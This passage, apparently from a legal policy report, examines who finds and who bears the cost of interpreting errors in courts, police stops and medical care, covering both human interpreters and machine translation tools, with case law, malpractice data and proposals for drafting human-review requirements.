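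The following Monday, the interpreters office called the judge to report that Kwok had been summarizing. The judge questioned three interpreters who had watched him work. They praised his interpreting of short answers but agreed that he had condensed the long ones. None identified a specific mistake, and the judge said nobody knew whether the summaries had harmed anyone. The defense lawyers hadn't known that Kwok lacked approval, so they had no reason to ask for a recording, which would have settled the matter.

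Most hearings have only one interpreter, so there is no colleague to report a problem. Interpretation for a defendant is even harder to check than interpretation for a witness, because a witness's answers enter the transcript in English, while what the interpreter whispers to a defendant usually isn't recorded. According to parliamentary testimony published on openparliament.ca, Canada addressed this by having interpreters speak aloud instead of directly into the accused's ear. The court records them, so the accused can later point to a passage that made no sense.

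### Objecting at the time

A lawyer who hears an error should object at once, tell the judge what the witness said and propose a better rendering. The judge can then question the interpreter and correct the record while the witness is still there to explain what he meant.

To do this, the lawyer needs to know the language or have help from someone who does. The Pro Bono Desk Manual's *Challenging Interpreter Competence*, a guide for volunteer lawyers, suggests hiring a second qualified interpreter, called a check interpreter, to monitor the court's interpreter. If that is impossible, the manual suggests asking to record the interpreted parts of the hearing and add the recording to the case record, though it warns that a court may not agree.

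Check interpreters work well when people can pay for them and the language has plenty of interpreters. California's standard rate for a certified contractor is $350 a day, so a check interpreter for a five-day trial would cost at least $1,750. The state has three certified Punjabi interpreters, and using one to check another would occupy two of them on a single case.

The two interpreters may also disagree. NAJIT's *Interpreter Error?* discusses an Arkansas case in which two translators gave opposite meanings to the same words in a recorded interview. NAJIT attributes the disagreement to how they heard the recording, since a word and its negation can sound alike. A third person could at least replay the recording, which isn't possible after an unrecorded hearing.

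A lawyer may also have good reason to keep quiet about an interpreting error. In *Huang*, the defense had challenged Chen with his earlier statements to a grand jury. If jurors learned that the interpreting was faulty, Chen could blame the interpreter for any contradiction. The lawyers for two of the defendants, Paul Park and Kwan Yue Cheoi, thought the cross-examination had gone as well as it ever would, and they wanted to finish the trial without the jury hearing about the errors.

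### What appeal courts do with an error

Three standards of review matter most, and they differ in how much the defendant has to show:

- Abuse of discretion applies to decisions that the law leaves to the judge, such as whether an uncertified interpreter will do. The appeal court accepts any reasonable choice.
- Harmless error applies when the defense objected and the judge wrongly overruled it. The conviction stands if the government shows that the error made no difference. For a constitutional error, it must show this beyond a reasonable doubt.
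- Plain error applies when nobody objected. The defendant must show that there was an error, that it was obvious, that it affected his substantial rights, and that it seriously damaged the fairness, integrity or public reputation of the proceedings.

Failing to object therefore moves the burden of proof from the government to the defendant. *Redman v. United States*, a District of Columbia case, quotes the usual justification, that letting a defendant stay silent and complain only after a guilty verdict would be "an open invitation to abuse". Shifting the burden is fair to a defendant whose lawyer noticed the error and gambled on an acquittal, but much less fair to one who had no way of noticing it.

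The rule also makes it harder to challenge a judge's use of the "reasonably available" exception in the Court Interpreters Act, because a defendant who doesn't object may later lack evidence that the judge was wrong. In *United States v. Paz* (1992), the defendant complained on appeal that her interpreter was uncertified. The Fifth Circuit found no abuse of discretion, partly because she had not objected and the record therefore didn't settle whether a certified interpreter had been available.

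Other defendants who waited to object have done no better. When a Washington restaurant owner named Ko complained of several interpreter problems on appeal, the D.C. Court of Appeals called some of them serious but found no plain error, because the trial judge could have fixed them if asked. In *Ball*, a witness's wife interpreted for him and, according to the defendant, added remarks of her own. The Fifth Circuit reviewed that complaint only for plain error and noted that no absolute rule barred such an appointment. The New York State-Federal Judicial Council (2025) now advises against using relatives, friends or a lawyer's staff, because they could influence the witness or compromise confidentiality.

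Some of these appeals deserve to fail. The defendant in *United States v. Benitez-Arzate* turned down the court's certified interpreter and used one his own lawyer had found. He then argued that his guilty plea was invalid because the one he chose was uncertified.

In *Huang*, the trial judge applied the Act more strictly than the appeal court did. He declared a mistrial for all four defendants because the Act's wording was mandatory. The Second Circuit held that an interpreter who summarizes departs from the Act, but that this justifies reversal only if the interpreter made the trial fundamentally unfair. The Tenth Circuit (1999) used the same test for a defendant who had no interpreter at all. Since nobody in *Huang* had shown an inaccuracy, the Second Circuit thought an appeal by Park or Cheoi would almost certainly have failed, so there was no need to stop their trial against their wishes.

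The Constitution forbids trying someone twice for the same offense, so the court ordered the charges against Park and Cheoi dismissed. The other two defendants could be tried again because they had asked for the mistrial. Hiring Kwok without checking did lose the prosecution its case against Park and Cheoi, but only because the judge had stopped the trial. A judge who reads *Huang* might reasonably conclude that it is safer to let a trial continue.

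A success rate for American appeals over interpreting is hard to find, and the cases above can't be used to estimate one because they are precedents that courts cite, not a random sample. The closest evidence is British. Durdiyeva (2026), in *Cultural, linguistic and procedural barriers to access to justice*, studied 271 tribunal decisions on second-level asylum and immigration appeals, drawn at random from 4,080. Her findings on language are examples rather than percentages, but they show what can succeed on appeal.

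One asylum seeker said he had been shot in the shoulder. The first judge disbelieved him partly because his doctor's notes mentioned only a "traumatic injury", and rejected his explanation that the language barrier had made the notes inaccurate. The higher tribunal threw out the whole decision. In another case, a judge relied on an appellant's statement that he was happy with the interpreter. The higher tribunal pointed out that a man who spoke no English could hardly have known whether the interpreter's English was accurate.

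That reasoning would help many American defendants, but British tribunals don't apply it consistently. A young man in a dispute over his age said that an interpreter had misunderstood his Sudanese dialect, and that he hadn't complained because he didn't know he could. The judge dismissed the complaint as lacking substance. A client may also be unable to argue later that a hearing was unfair if their lawyer fails to question them at the hearing about a suspected interpreting error.

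Recordings help in Britain too. In another recent asylum appeal, the appellant obtained a certified translation of part of his recorded interview with officials, and used it to ask the Upper Tribunal for permission to add a ground of appeal. Officials don't record the shorter screening interviews, so he couldn't check the interpreting in his. Durdiyeva recommends that judges check understanding throughout a hearing, for example by asking people to explain in their own words what they have just been asked. This takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on anyone knowing both languages.

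### What the interpreter risks

Interpreters swear to interpret accurately, and one who deliberately misleads a court could face prosecution, but an honest mistake isn't a crime. North Dakota's courts quote a state law under which an interpreter who ignores a subpoena to interpret is guilty of contempt, but that law doesn't punish bad interpreting. Interpreters can be disciplined, but only if someone complains in time.

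Damages suits are rare, partly because of immunity. Judges can't be sued for their decisions, and courts have extended this immunity to some of the people who work for them. In *Duvall v. County of Kitsap*, a dispute about captions for a litigant, a partly dissenting judge cited precedent protecting clerks and administrators who "perform tasks that are an integral part of the judicial process". Interpreting a witness's testimony seems to be such a task. But the majority refused to grant the administrator immunity, so it is unclear how far the protection extends even for court staff.

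Published rulings on whether interpreters have immunity are hard to find. In 1993 the Supreme Court held that court reporters don't have it, because taking down words verbatim doesn't involve the judgment that immunity is meant to protect. An interpreter has a better claim to immunity than a reporter because she has to choose words, but she doesn't decide anyone's rights.

A suit would be difficult even without immunity. The defendant would need to prove what was said in the original language and show that the error changed the result. He would usually have to get his conviction overturned before suing, and the plain error rule makes that unlikely.

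It is reasonable to protect interpreters from lawsuits, because they work at speed, can't revise, and would soon be fewer if defendants could sue over every poor word choice. But other people then bear the consequences of errors. Defendants may spend years in prison, the public pays for any retrial, and in *Huang* the prosecution lost its case against two men. Nothing in the opinion suggests that Kwok was penalized. Certified interpreters promise accuracy but are seldom held responsible for errors, so certification mainly serves to make errors less likely.

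### Is the interpreter a conduit or a witness?

Interpreters also work in police interviews, which creates a different problem when prosecutors want to use the suspect's statements. A police officer who speaks no Creole can testify only to what the interpreter said in English, not to what a Creole-speaking suspect said. Defendants have therefore argued that the interpreter must come to court and answer questions.

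Most federal courts disagree. Xu (2014), in *Confrontation and the Law of Evidence*, describes the "language conduit theory", which lets a court treat the interpreter as the defendant's agent, so that the interpreter's English counts as the defendant's own words. The theory developed under the hearsay rules, which restrict evidence of what people said outside court. In *United States v. Nazemian* (1991), the Ninth Circuit also used it to answer an objection under the Sixth Amendment, which guarantees defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. The interpreter, who never testified, was a friend of the government's informant, as the same court later noted in *United States v. Garcia*.

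The argument is that if the words are the defendant's own, he can't complain that he had no chance to cross-examine himself. Under *Nazemian*, courts decide whether the words are his by considering who supplied the interpreter, whether she had a motive to distort what was said, how skilled she was, and whether people's later actions fit the translation.

In 2004, the Supreme Court's *Crawford v. Washington* made this approach harder to defend. It held that when a statement is "testimonial", as answers to a police interrogation are, a judge's view that it is reliable can't replace cross-examination. The Eleventh Circuit applied that principle to interpreters in *United States v. Charles* (2013). Manoucheka Charles arrived in Miami from Haiti with an altered travel document, and an officer questioned her through an interpreter on the phone. The only disputed issue at trial was whether she knew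 about the alteration, and the only evidence that she did was the officer's account of what the interpreter had told him, including that Charles had noticed on the plane that the document was "illegal".

The court held that Charles made the statements in Creole and the interpreter made the ones in English. Interpreters convey concepts and rarely have an exact equivalent for each word, so the defense should have been able to ask which Creole word the interpreter had translated as "illegal" and what else it could mean. Ross gives a similar example in a University of Chicago Law Review comment, of a driver who supposedly said his car was "loaded". Unless someone questions the interpreter, a jury can't tell whether he meant drugs or ordinary goods.

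Charles lost her appeal even though the court agreed with her argument. Her lawyer hadn't objected at trial, so she had to show that the error was "plain", and it wasn't, because no binding precedent had yet settled the question.

Other courts have mostly continued to follow *Nazemian*. In *United States v. Saldana-Sanchez* (2023), a magistrate judge in the District Court of the Virgin Islands reasoned that an interpreter who repeats someone's words isn't testifying to anything herself, and that questions such as where a person was born leave little room for error. The judge still wanted more information on the four factors, since the government had supplied none about the phone interpreter's qualifications.

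The magistrate judge is probably right about simple questions. The theory is weakest for cases like Charles's, where a conviction depends on one word. It is odd to call someone a defendant's agent when the government hired her and the defendant can't understand what she says on his behalf. Under the *Nazemian* factors, a credential also makes an interpreter less likely to have to testify. According to Lexplug's case brief *United States v. Ulises Lucas-Hernandez*, the Ninth Circuit considers it "even more critical" to examine the language skills of someone who has never been tested.

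Calling the interpreter to testify may achieve little, because a phone interpreter who takes many calls a day is unlikely to remember one Creole word months later. Ito (2016) proposes recording interpreted police interviews and having a certified interpreter authenticate them. The defense could then question someone who has just listened to the original. In 2022, the Eleventh Circuit similarly allowed translated transcripts of phone calls without testimony from the original translator, because other witnesses had vouched for the translations and faced cross-examination.

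### Software can't be sworn

A translation program fits neither theory well. Under *Charles*, someone other than the defendant made the English statement, but the Federal Rules of Evidence define the maker of a statement as a person. A court might conclude that nobody made the English statement, which would leave the defendant no one to confront. Software could then face less scrutiny than a human interpreter on the phone.

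*Nazemian*'s factors at least give a judge questions to ask about translation software. The police usually supply it, and it has no motive to lie. The judge can assess its skill from test results in the particular language, which could help the prosecution in Spanish but hurt it badly in Burmese. The ordinary rules of evidence also let a judge demand proof that a process produces accurate results before admitting its output.

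An oath wouldn't prevent honest mistakes. But a person can swear to what the software received and produced, and a qualified translator can compare the two and answer questions. If somebody saves both sides of the conversation, software could even be easier to check than the interpreter in *Charles*, whose Creole was lost when the call ended.

### Police officers with translation apps

In September 2017, Kansas trooper Ryan Wolting stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, whose car had a suspended registration. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English, so Wolting typed questions into Google Translate and had him read the Spanish. Wolting asked to search the car and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a federal district court in Kansas ruled that the prosecution couldn't use the drugs as evidence.

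Wolting testified that he had typed "Can I search the car?" or something close to it. Google translated this into Spanish as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which it translated back into English as "Can I find the car". A Spanish speaker might have guessed the meaning, but Cruz-Zamora had said several times that he didn't understand, nine by one interpreter's count, and he seemed confused just before he said "Yeah…yeah. Go."

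Much of the case depended on a missing record. The patrol car's camera had captured Cruz-Zamora's answers, but nobody had saved the questions Wolting typed or the Spanish that appeared on the screen. The government has to prove that a person freely and clearly agreed to a search, so the missing record weakened its case. It would have weakened Cruz-Zamora's case instead on an appeal from a conviction, where the defendant usually has to prove the error.

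The government also argued that Wolting had relied on the program in good faith, since an officer who speaks no Spanish can't tell whether a human interpreter is accurate either. That is true, but a human interpreter would have known what a trooper beside a stopped car meant by "search". Wolting admitted that a live interpreter would have been more reliable. The court accepted that an officer might reasonably use the program to ask for a name or destination, but not to get consent to a search. It distinguished a 2017 Texas case, *Salas Antuna*, in which the officer had also asked in English and the driver responded by opening the trunk.

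Pennsylvania's Superior Court reached a similar result in 2021, according to The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026). A trooper and a Spanish-speaking driver named Carmenates had passed a phone with a translation app back and forth. The app left some of Carmenates's long answers untranslated and turned another into a sentence about a bear and a suitcase. The trooper had professionally translated consent forms in his car but didn't use them.

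These rulings hold the police accountable in a way that is rare in interpreting cases. The police chose the tool, could have used a better one, and lost the evidence. But the rule works only when the police want to use what they found in court. The same blog post describes a Palestinian construction worker whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". No Arabic-speaking officer had read the original. The police released him after several hours, and there was no evidence for a court to exclude.

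Courts can be more lenient about untrained human interpreters. In 2025 a San Francisco judge had to decide whether a defendant had knowingly refused to come to his hearing. Jail staff had asked another inmate to interpret for them, and the judge found this reasonable, according to Slator's *San Francisco Superior Court Judge Okays Inmate to Interpret for Defendant*.

In November 2026, officers in Bhopal, India, reportedly used ChatGPT to translate a Tanzanian student's rape allegations into Hindi, and arrested two men. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Enters Bhopal Rape Probe* (2026) notes that reports didn't establish whether anyone had checked the translation. Using the chatbot may have been better than making her wait for an interpreter. But if the case goes to trial, a translation error could hurt her, because a defense lawyer could treat any difference between the Hindi complaint and her testimony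 as a sign that she had changed her story.

### A chatbot translation in an asylum case

Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, reports that on October 5, 2026, a British immigration judge dealt with a chatbot's translation in a protection appeal. The appellant's witness had submitted a letter in English that ended with an offer to adapt it "to a formal affidavit format", which the judge recognized as the kind of question a chatbot asks its user.

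The witness had first testified that his daughter translated the letter. When the judge asked about AI, he said that he had written it in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it, and had his daughter compare the two versions. The judge thought it unfortunate that the appellant's solicitors had filed the letter without noticing. The other side didn't argue that the translation made the evidence less reliable, so the case doesn't settle how much weight such a letter deserves.

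The daughter's check was a form of human review, perhaps a good one, but she evidently missed an entire sentence that wasn't her father's. The judge caught it because it was in English and plainly out of place. If ChatGPT had instead changed a date in the letter, no one who read only the English would have noticed. The law firm Clarkslegal, in *AI vs Home Office approved translations*, finds little clear official guidance on AI translations in British immigration cases. For now, much depends on whether the other side asks to see the original Arabic.

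## How errors in medical care are found and who is liable

A court hearing leaves at least an English transcript, but a medical visit usually leaves only the clinician's notes, which record what the clinician understood. If a patient says she takes a drug twice a day and her nephew interprets it as twice a week, the chart will show the wrong dose and the next doctor will rely on it. Such an error may be discovered only when the treatment fails and somebody takes the history again.

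Hospitals also collect incident reports from staff, but these are hard to interpret. MagMutual's *Caring for Patients with Limited English Proficiency (LEP)*, advice from a malpractice insurer, gives rates of harm of 49.1% for patients with limited English and 29.5% for those who speak it well. The figures match those in a pilot study by Divi, Koss and colleagues, which measured the share of reported incidents that physically injured the patient, not the share of all patients harmed. Language barriers may make incidents more serious, but the gap could also arise because staff miss minor incidents when they can't talk to the patient.

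### The Willie Ramirez case

On January 22, 1980, Willie Ramirez, a healthy 18-year-old athlete in South Florida, developed a sudden, intense headache and fell into a coma. He had eaten a fast-food hamburger earlier that day, and his Cuban family thought it had made him sick. At the hospital they described him as "intoxicado", which among Cubans can mean sick from something one ate or drank. The emergency room doctor took it to mean a drug overdose, according to *Tool Helps Hospital Staff Improve Communications for Patients with Limited English Skills* (Clancy, 2012).

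The doctor spoke no Spanish, so he questioned Ramirez's mother through her friend, who spoke poor English, and the friend's daughter, Ramirez's 15-year-old girlfriend. The girlfriend mentioned that the couple had been arguing, and the doctor concluded that Ramirez had taken an overdose on purpose. Ramirez's mother later insisted that she had told the doctor, in English, that there had been no alcohol or drugs. Price-Wise reconstructed the case in *An Intoxicating Error* from interviews with the family, the doctors and the lawyers.

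The doctor in charge of intensive care was Bolivian and spoke fluent Spanish, but he didn't go over the history again with the family. Price-Wise attributes this to disdain for working-class Cubans. The doctor told her that a brain hemorrhage isn't the first thing a doctor thinks of on seeing a young, comatose Hispanic man, according to a review by Paradigm Education. The team treated Ramirez for an overdose for about a day and a half while his brain bled. Surgery came too late, and he lost the use of his arms and legs. The family and the health care provider settled for $71 million to pay for a lifetime of 24-hour care, according to Working Immigrants' *An intoxicating error* (2016).

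Retellings often blame an interpreter, as an Oregon interpreter did in WSHU's *In The Hospital, A Bad Translation Can Destroy A Life* (2014). In Price-Wise's account, nobody called a qualified interpreter because both sides believed they were communicating well enough. Her account is more reliable because it rests on interviews with the people involved. It also shifts the blame from an interpreter's mistake to the hospital's failure to use a qualified interpreter.

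The emergency doctor told Price-Wise that he had trouble following the conversation but got the gist. A malpractice lawyer would look for that admission, because a doctor who knows he is missing part of the patient's history has a reason to get help.

The family was also wrong about the cause, so even a perfect interpretation would have pointed the doctor toward food poisoning. A hospital's lawyer could argue that the right word would have changed nothing. The stronger argument is that food poisoning is a poor explanation for a coma, so the doctor would have had to keep looking. Because the parties settled, no court decided how much of the harm came from the language error.

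### What malpractice claims show

Quan and Lynch's 2010 report for the University of California, Berkeley and the National Health Law Program is still the source most writers cite for the cost of these errors. They examined 1,373 malpractice claims, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Medical interpreters in short supply as health coverage grows*. The claims came from four states and one insurer, and language barriers played a significant part in 35 of them, or 2.5%.

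Legal fees on those 35 claims came to $2.8 million, more than the $2.3 million that the insurer paid out in compensation, according to Urology Times' *Adequate translation services crucial; here's why*. That averages about $66,000 in compensation and $80,000 in legal fees per claim. Five patients died and others lost legs or suffered organ damage, according to the law firm Nelson Hardiman.

In 32 of the 35 cases, the provider hadn't used a competent interpreter, Youdelman and de Kervor note. Family members or friends interpreted in 12, and two of those people were minors. In one case, emergency doctors diagnosed a nine-year-old Vietnamese girl with stomach flu and prescribed Reglan, which doctors don't usually recommend for children. Undark's *Where Interpreters Are Scarce, Immigrant Health Care Is Lost in Translation* reports that staff talked to the girl and her 16-year-old brother because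 their parents spoke no English. The family went home with instructions in English to come back if she had certain side effects. She died after a reaction to the drug.

The 32 cases don't prove that missing interpreters caused the injuries, because Quan and Lynch didn't compare them with patients who weren't harmed, many of whom may also have lacked a competent interpreter. The 2.5% is also a poor measure of how common language errors are. Patients with an insecure immigration status are less likely to bring a claim, as *Medical Interpreting Services for Refugees in Canada* points out, and patients who never learn of a mistranslation can't sue over it. In a KFF survey cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *What the New U.S. Civil Rights Language Access Report Means for Healthcare*, 30% of adults with limited English who had used health care in the past three years reported difficulty understanding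 a provider's instructions.

### Who can be sued

A patient harmed by a language error has up to five possible defendants under American law. The details vary by state.

| Defendant | Legal ground | What the patient must prove | Usual defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Malpractice; lack of informed consent | Care fell below the professional standard, or the patient never got an explanation of the risks that she could understand, and injury followed | Communication seemed adequate, and a better conversation would have led to the same treatment |
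| Hospital | Its employees' negligence; its own failure to arrange interpreters; civil rights law | An employee was negligent, or the hospital's arrangements were unreasonable, and injury followed. Federal civil rights damages usually require intent | The doctor was an independent contractor, or the patient refused an interpreter |
| Interpreter | Negligence | What each person said, that a competent interpreter would have conveyed it correctly, and that the error caused injury | Nobody recorded the conversation, or the clinician should have noticed |
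| Language company | The interpreter's negligence; careless vetting; false claims about credentials | The company was responsible for the interpreter or misdescribed her, and this caused loss | The interpreter was an independent contractor |
| Software vendor | Product liability; negligence | The software was defective or lacked a proper warning, and this caused injury | Software isn't a product, its terms ruled out medical use, or the clinician should have checked |

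Causation is often the hardest thing to prove. A patient who got the wrong dose because of a mistranslated number has a fairly direct case. In an informed consent case, the patient usually has to persuade the court that a reasonable person who understood the risks would have refused the treatment. Cahill and Shepard describe a patient who was unhappy with the result of her procedure and sued for malpractice and emotional distress. She argued that she couldn't have consented because the physician had used no translation services, even for the preoperative paperwork. Her signature on an English form would help the defense less than it normally does, but she would still have to show that she would have refused the procedure.

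Consent can also be a safety check. According to a 2010 BMJ blog post, a California surgeon removed the wrong kidney from Francisco Torres, a 72-year-old Spanish speaker with a kidney tumor, after failing to provide an interpreter before Torres consented. The state fined the hospital, and Torres's side sued both the hospital and the surgeon for negligence. Removing the wrong kidney is negligent with or without an interpreter, but a patient who understands which kidney the surgeon plans to remove has a chance to object.

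Hospital interpreters are legally easier to sue than court interpreters, who can share a judge's immunity because they help the judge decide cases. But suing a hospital interpreter is rarely worthwhile, because most interpreters have little money, many work as contractors without insurance, and the patient seldom has a record of the original words.

Alliant's *Interpreters Claims Scenario*, a broker's account adapted from a real claim, shows how the same problems affect a language company. The company sent a contractor to interpret in American Sign Language at a fertility consultation. The patient complained that the contractor interpreted so badly that her husband had to help, added emotional comments of her own and wasn't properly certified. Without a transcript, neither side could easily establish what the interpreter had done, so her mistakes would have been hard to prove at trial. But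 her credentials were easy to check, and the company's website had promised certified interpreters. The company's insurer paid $50,000 to settle, and the company agreed to change its advertising.

### Does a qualified interpreter change the outcome of a lawsuit?

Failing to use a qualified interpreter helps the patient prove negligence but doesn't automatically prove it. Some states treat breaking a safety rule as negligence in itself if the rule was meant to prevent that kind of injury, while others treat it as evidence that a jury may consider. A hospital can argue that the federal health care rule exists to prevent discrimination and doesn't set the standard of medical care.

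That argument is weaker than it looks. The HHS Office for Civil Rights wrote in a 2024 letter that when staff offer a treatment option, the interpreter must convey it so that the patient fully understands the consequences of accepting or refusing. The letter doesn't bind a court, but an expert witness can cite it as what careful hospitals do, and so can a lawyer who finds that staff ignored the hospital's own policy requiring an interpreter.

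Using a qualified interpreter gives the hospital good but incomplete protection against liability. If the chart shows the interpreter's name or identification number, the hospital can rebut an accusation that it didn't try to provide one. A documented refusal also helps if the patient understood the offer. The clinician still has to practice competent medicine, and the hospital may still be liable for the mistakes of an interpreter it employs. In three of Quan and Lynch's 35 cases, the provider faced a claim even though it had apparently used a competent interpreter.

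The interpreter contributes more by preventing the injury. A professional who heard "intoxicado" could have asked the family what they meant before speaking to the doctor.

### Complaints and civil rights suits

A patient who wasn't physically injured has no malpractice case worth bringing. She can complain to the HHS Office for Civil Rights, normally within 180 days, without a lawyer and without proving that the missing interpreter changed her treatment. The office investigates and, if it finds a violation, usually negotiates an agreement on policies, staff training and monitoring. The patient generally gets no money. The office can ultimately move to cut off federal funding, but losing Medicare payments could close a hospital and hurt the patients the rule protects, so the threat isn't very credible when a hospital has failed to provide an interpreter only a few times.

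Separate counts of language complaints and settlements for 2025 and 2026 are hard to find and may become harder to produce. In 2026 the office proposed removing limited English proficiency as its own category on the complaint form and putting "languages spoken" under national origin instead. Fifty-three organizations objected in American Atheists' *Comment on Proposed Changes to Civil Rights and Conscience Complaint Form* (2026). They argued that a Navajo speaker may not think of her language as a matter of national origin, and that the protection also covers people who speak some English but can't read it. The change wouldn't remove anybody's rights, but it would make it harder for patients to recognize their complaint on the form and for outsiders to tell whether the office was acting on such complaints.

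The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026) reports on a federal investigation into hospitals and food assistance. It lists recurring problems, including limited data on language needs, too little use of available services, and reliance on untrained interpreters, some of them children. According to a commission fact sheet (2026), many community organizations said that hospitals provide better language access than social services offices, perhaps because of Section 1557, the health care rule. These are opinions, and hospitals may also do better because they have more money.

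Patients who sue over language under federal civil rights law usually have to show intentional discrimination. Section 1557 borrows its remedies from older statutes, including Title VI, so most courts apply the limit from *Alexander v. Sandoval*. A hospital that forgot to call an interpreter has not intentionally discriminated. A patient has a better argument if staff knew she couldn't understand them, had a telephone interpreter available and refused to use it.

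The second obstacle is *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022). Jane Cummings, who is deaf and legally blind, asked a Texas physical therapy provider for a sign language interpreter. The provider refused and offered to communicate through notes, lip reading and gestures instead. She went elsewhere and sued under the Rehabilitation Act and Section 1557, seeking damages for humiliation and distress.

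The Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three. It reasoned that an organization accepting federal money agrees to conditions much as it would in a contract, and that courts don't normally award damages for emotional distress when someone breaks a contract. The Court had ruled out punitive damages on similar reasoning in 2002. Title VI also attaches conditions to federal money, so the ruling very probably applies to claims about spoken languages as well.

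After *Cummings*, a patient who proves intentional discrimination can seek a court order and compensation for financial losses, but not for emotional distress. Distress is often the main harm when a patient sits through a frightening appointment without understanding it, and she may have no financial losses. Lawyers therefore have little reason to take such cases unless the patient was also physically injured or a state law offers better remedies.

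Deaf patients have more options because the Americans with Disabilities Act lets them seek a court order without proving intent. Linda Adams, who is deaf, sued Cleveland Clinic Florida for not providing an interpreter, according to the Southeast ADA Center. The clinic settled in December 2020 and agreed to train its staff. Adams had an order to enforce, and by January 2022 the two sides were back before the judge, arguing over civil contempt. In Texas, a deaf couple's lawsuit over communication during their daughter's cancer treatment led to a federal investigation and then a settlement, according to *Doctors Hospital Agrees to Settle Claim Alleging Failure to Provide Effective Communication*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas.

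State law can make refusing an interpreter expensive. Irma Gerena, a deaf patient, sued Robert Fogari, a New Jersey rheumatologist, under state and federal law for not providing the interpreter she requested, and a jury awarded her $400,000, according to ABA Journal's *Deaf Patient to Get Record $400K from N.J. Doc*. Fogari argued that he couldn't afford an interpreter when her insurer paid him only $49 a visit, but his tax returns showed an income of more than $400,000.

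His complaint about the price had some basis. A survey by the American Medical Association, cited by Urology Times, found that interpreting can cost $150 or more per visit, and Youdelman and de Kervor report that Medicare and most private insurers don't reimburse it. At $150 a visit, the $400,000 award would pay for about 2,700 interpreted visits. A doctor who expects such a verdict less than once in 2,700 visits saves money by refusing to provide interpreters, and this award was a record. Hospitals have a stronger financial reason to comply. A 2017 study that Youdelman and de Kervor cite estimated that easier access to interpreters reduced readmissions, saving a hospital about $161,000 a month after the cost of the interpreters.

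### How contracts move the risk

Hospitals often buy interpreting from a company, and the contract determines who ultimately pays for a mistake. In a typical indemnity clause, the company promises to cover the hospital's losses if its interpreter was negligent. The patient isn't a party to the contract, so she can still sue the hospital, which must then seek the money from the company. The clause may cap the amount, and it is worth little if the company has no insurance.

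The contract also can't transfer the hospital's duty under Section 1557, so a hospital that hires a telephone interpreting service must still make sure the service's interpreters are qualified. Alliant advises language companies to check credentials thoroughly and to consider requiring contractors to carry their own errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. Hospitals could sensibly require proof of both from the company.

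Ordinary malpractice insurance may not cover a failure to provide an interpreter. Fogari's insurer refused to defend him or pay the award because Gerena had sued him for discrimination. A doctor's insurance could therefore cover misunderstanding a patient but not refusing to pay for the interpreter who would have prevented it.

Software contracts usually shift risk toward the customer. Google's standard notice for its cloud translation service disclaims any warranty of accuracy or reliability. Its cloud terms in 2025 barred customers from using its generative AI for clinical purposes. Companies that sell medical interpreting software can't sensibly forbid medical use, but they can cap their liability and require the hospital to have a person check the output.

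A patient who never agreed to these terms isn't necessarily bound by them, but the terms can still help the vendor argue that the hospital misused the product. They may hurt the hospital even more, because a jury is unlikely to sympathize with a hospital that used a free app for a discharge after the app's maker had told customers not to rely on it. Before buying such software, a hospital should find out whether its malpractice insurer will cover errors made with it.

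### Liability for interpretation software

As of December 2026, published malpractice suits or settlements over machine interpretation in medical care are hard to find. This is weak evidence that the software does no harm, because patients seldom have a record of the interpretation and many settlements are confidential.

An early lawsuit would probably be against the hospital. The federal rule requires the hospital to offer a qualified interpreter for a conversation, so a hospital that gave the patient only an app would have to explain why it broke the rule and why the app was wrong. The vendor would then argue that the clinician should have caught the error, although a clinician who speaks only English could not do that.

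Saving the audio and the translated text would solve much of the problem of proof, but recording patients creates another legal risk. In November 2025 a patient filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, alleging that it had used AI to record clinic visits without proper consent. Hospitals should ask permission in the patient's language, through a human interpreter, before they record.

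A patient suing over a defective product often doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, but American courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go forward against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide. The decision came early in the case and concerned the design of a companion chatbot, so it only modestly supports a patient suing over a mistranslated dose.

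The law firm Manatt reported in *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (Manatt Health, 2026) that state legislators had introduced about 20 bills on liability for AI tools so far in 2026, but no state had passed one. California already had such a law, AB 316, which was enacted in 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't create a new right to sue, and defendants can still argue that the software didn't cause the injury or that someone else was at fault.

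Two of the bills Manatt Health describes would matter more for interpreting. One would extend malpractice to negligent or excessive reliance on AI in patient care. The other would stop developers and deployers from avoiding liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the AI. The second is more useful for translation, since it would block the vendor's most convenient defense when the clinician can't read the output.

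In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI's maker under the state's Medical Practice Act, alleging that a chatbot had posed as a licensed psychiatrist. The state didn't have to wait for a patient to be injured before suing. A state would struggle to bring an equivalent case over interpreting software, because most states don't require medical interpreters to have a license.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient must still prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but she doesn't have to prove negligence. The maker can't use a contract to exclude its liability to her. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.

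Under the directive, a court can also order the maker to disclose relevant material once the patient has presented a plausible claim, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. The directive doesn't cover a human interpreter's mistakes, which fall under national negligence law. A patient in Germany or Spain could soon find it easier to recover damages from the maker of a faulty app than from a careless interpreter, although either claim will probably fail if nobody can reconstruct what the doctor said.

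## Writing a human requirement for other uses of AI

Legislators have started to require humans in therapy, insurance and other work that software can now attempt. Most of these laws are a year or two old, but interpreter laws have existed for almost fifty years, long enough to see which drafting choices matter.

### Seven choices for a drafter

| Choice | Experience with interpreters | Option for other uses of AI |
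|---|---|---|
| Which decisions need a human | Ohio asks whether an error could affect a case or someone's rights. Wisconsin lawmakers preferred to go by the type of charge. | Go by the harm an error could do, and cover simple software as well as AI |
| What credential | Examinations exist for few languages, so courts and hospitals often judge skill themselves | Require a license in the task, and test whether reviewers catch planted errors |
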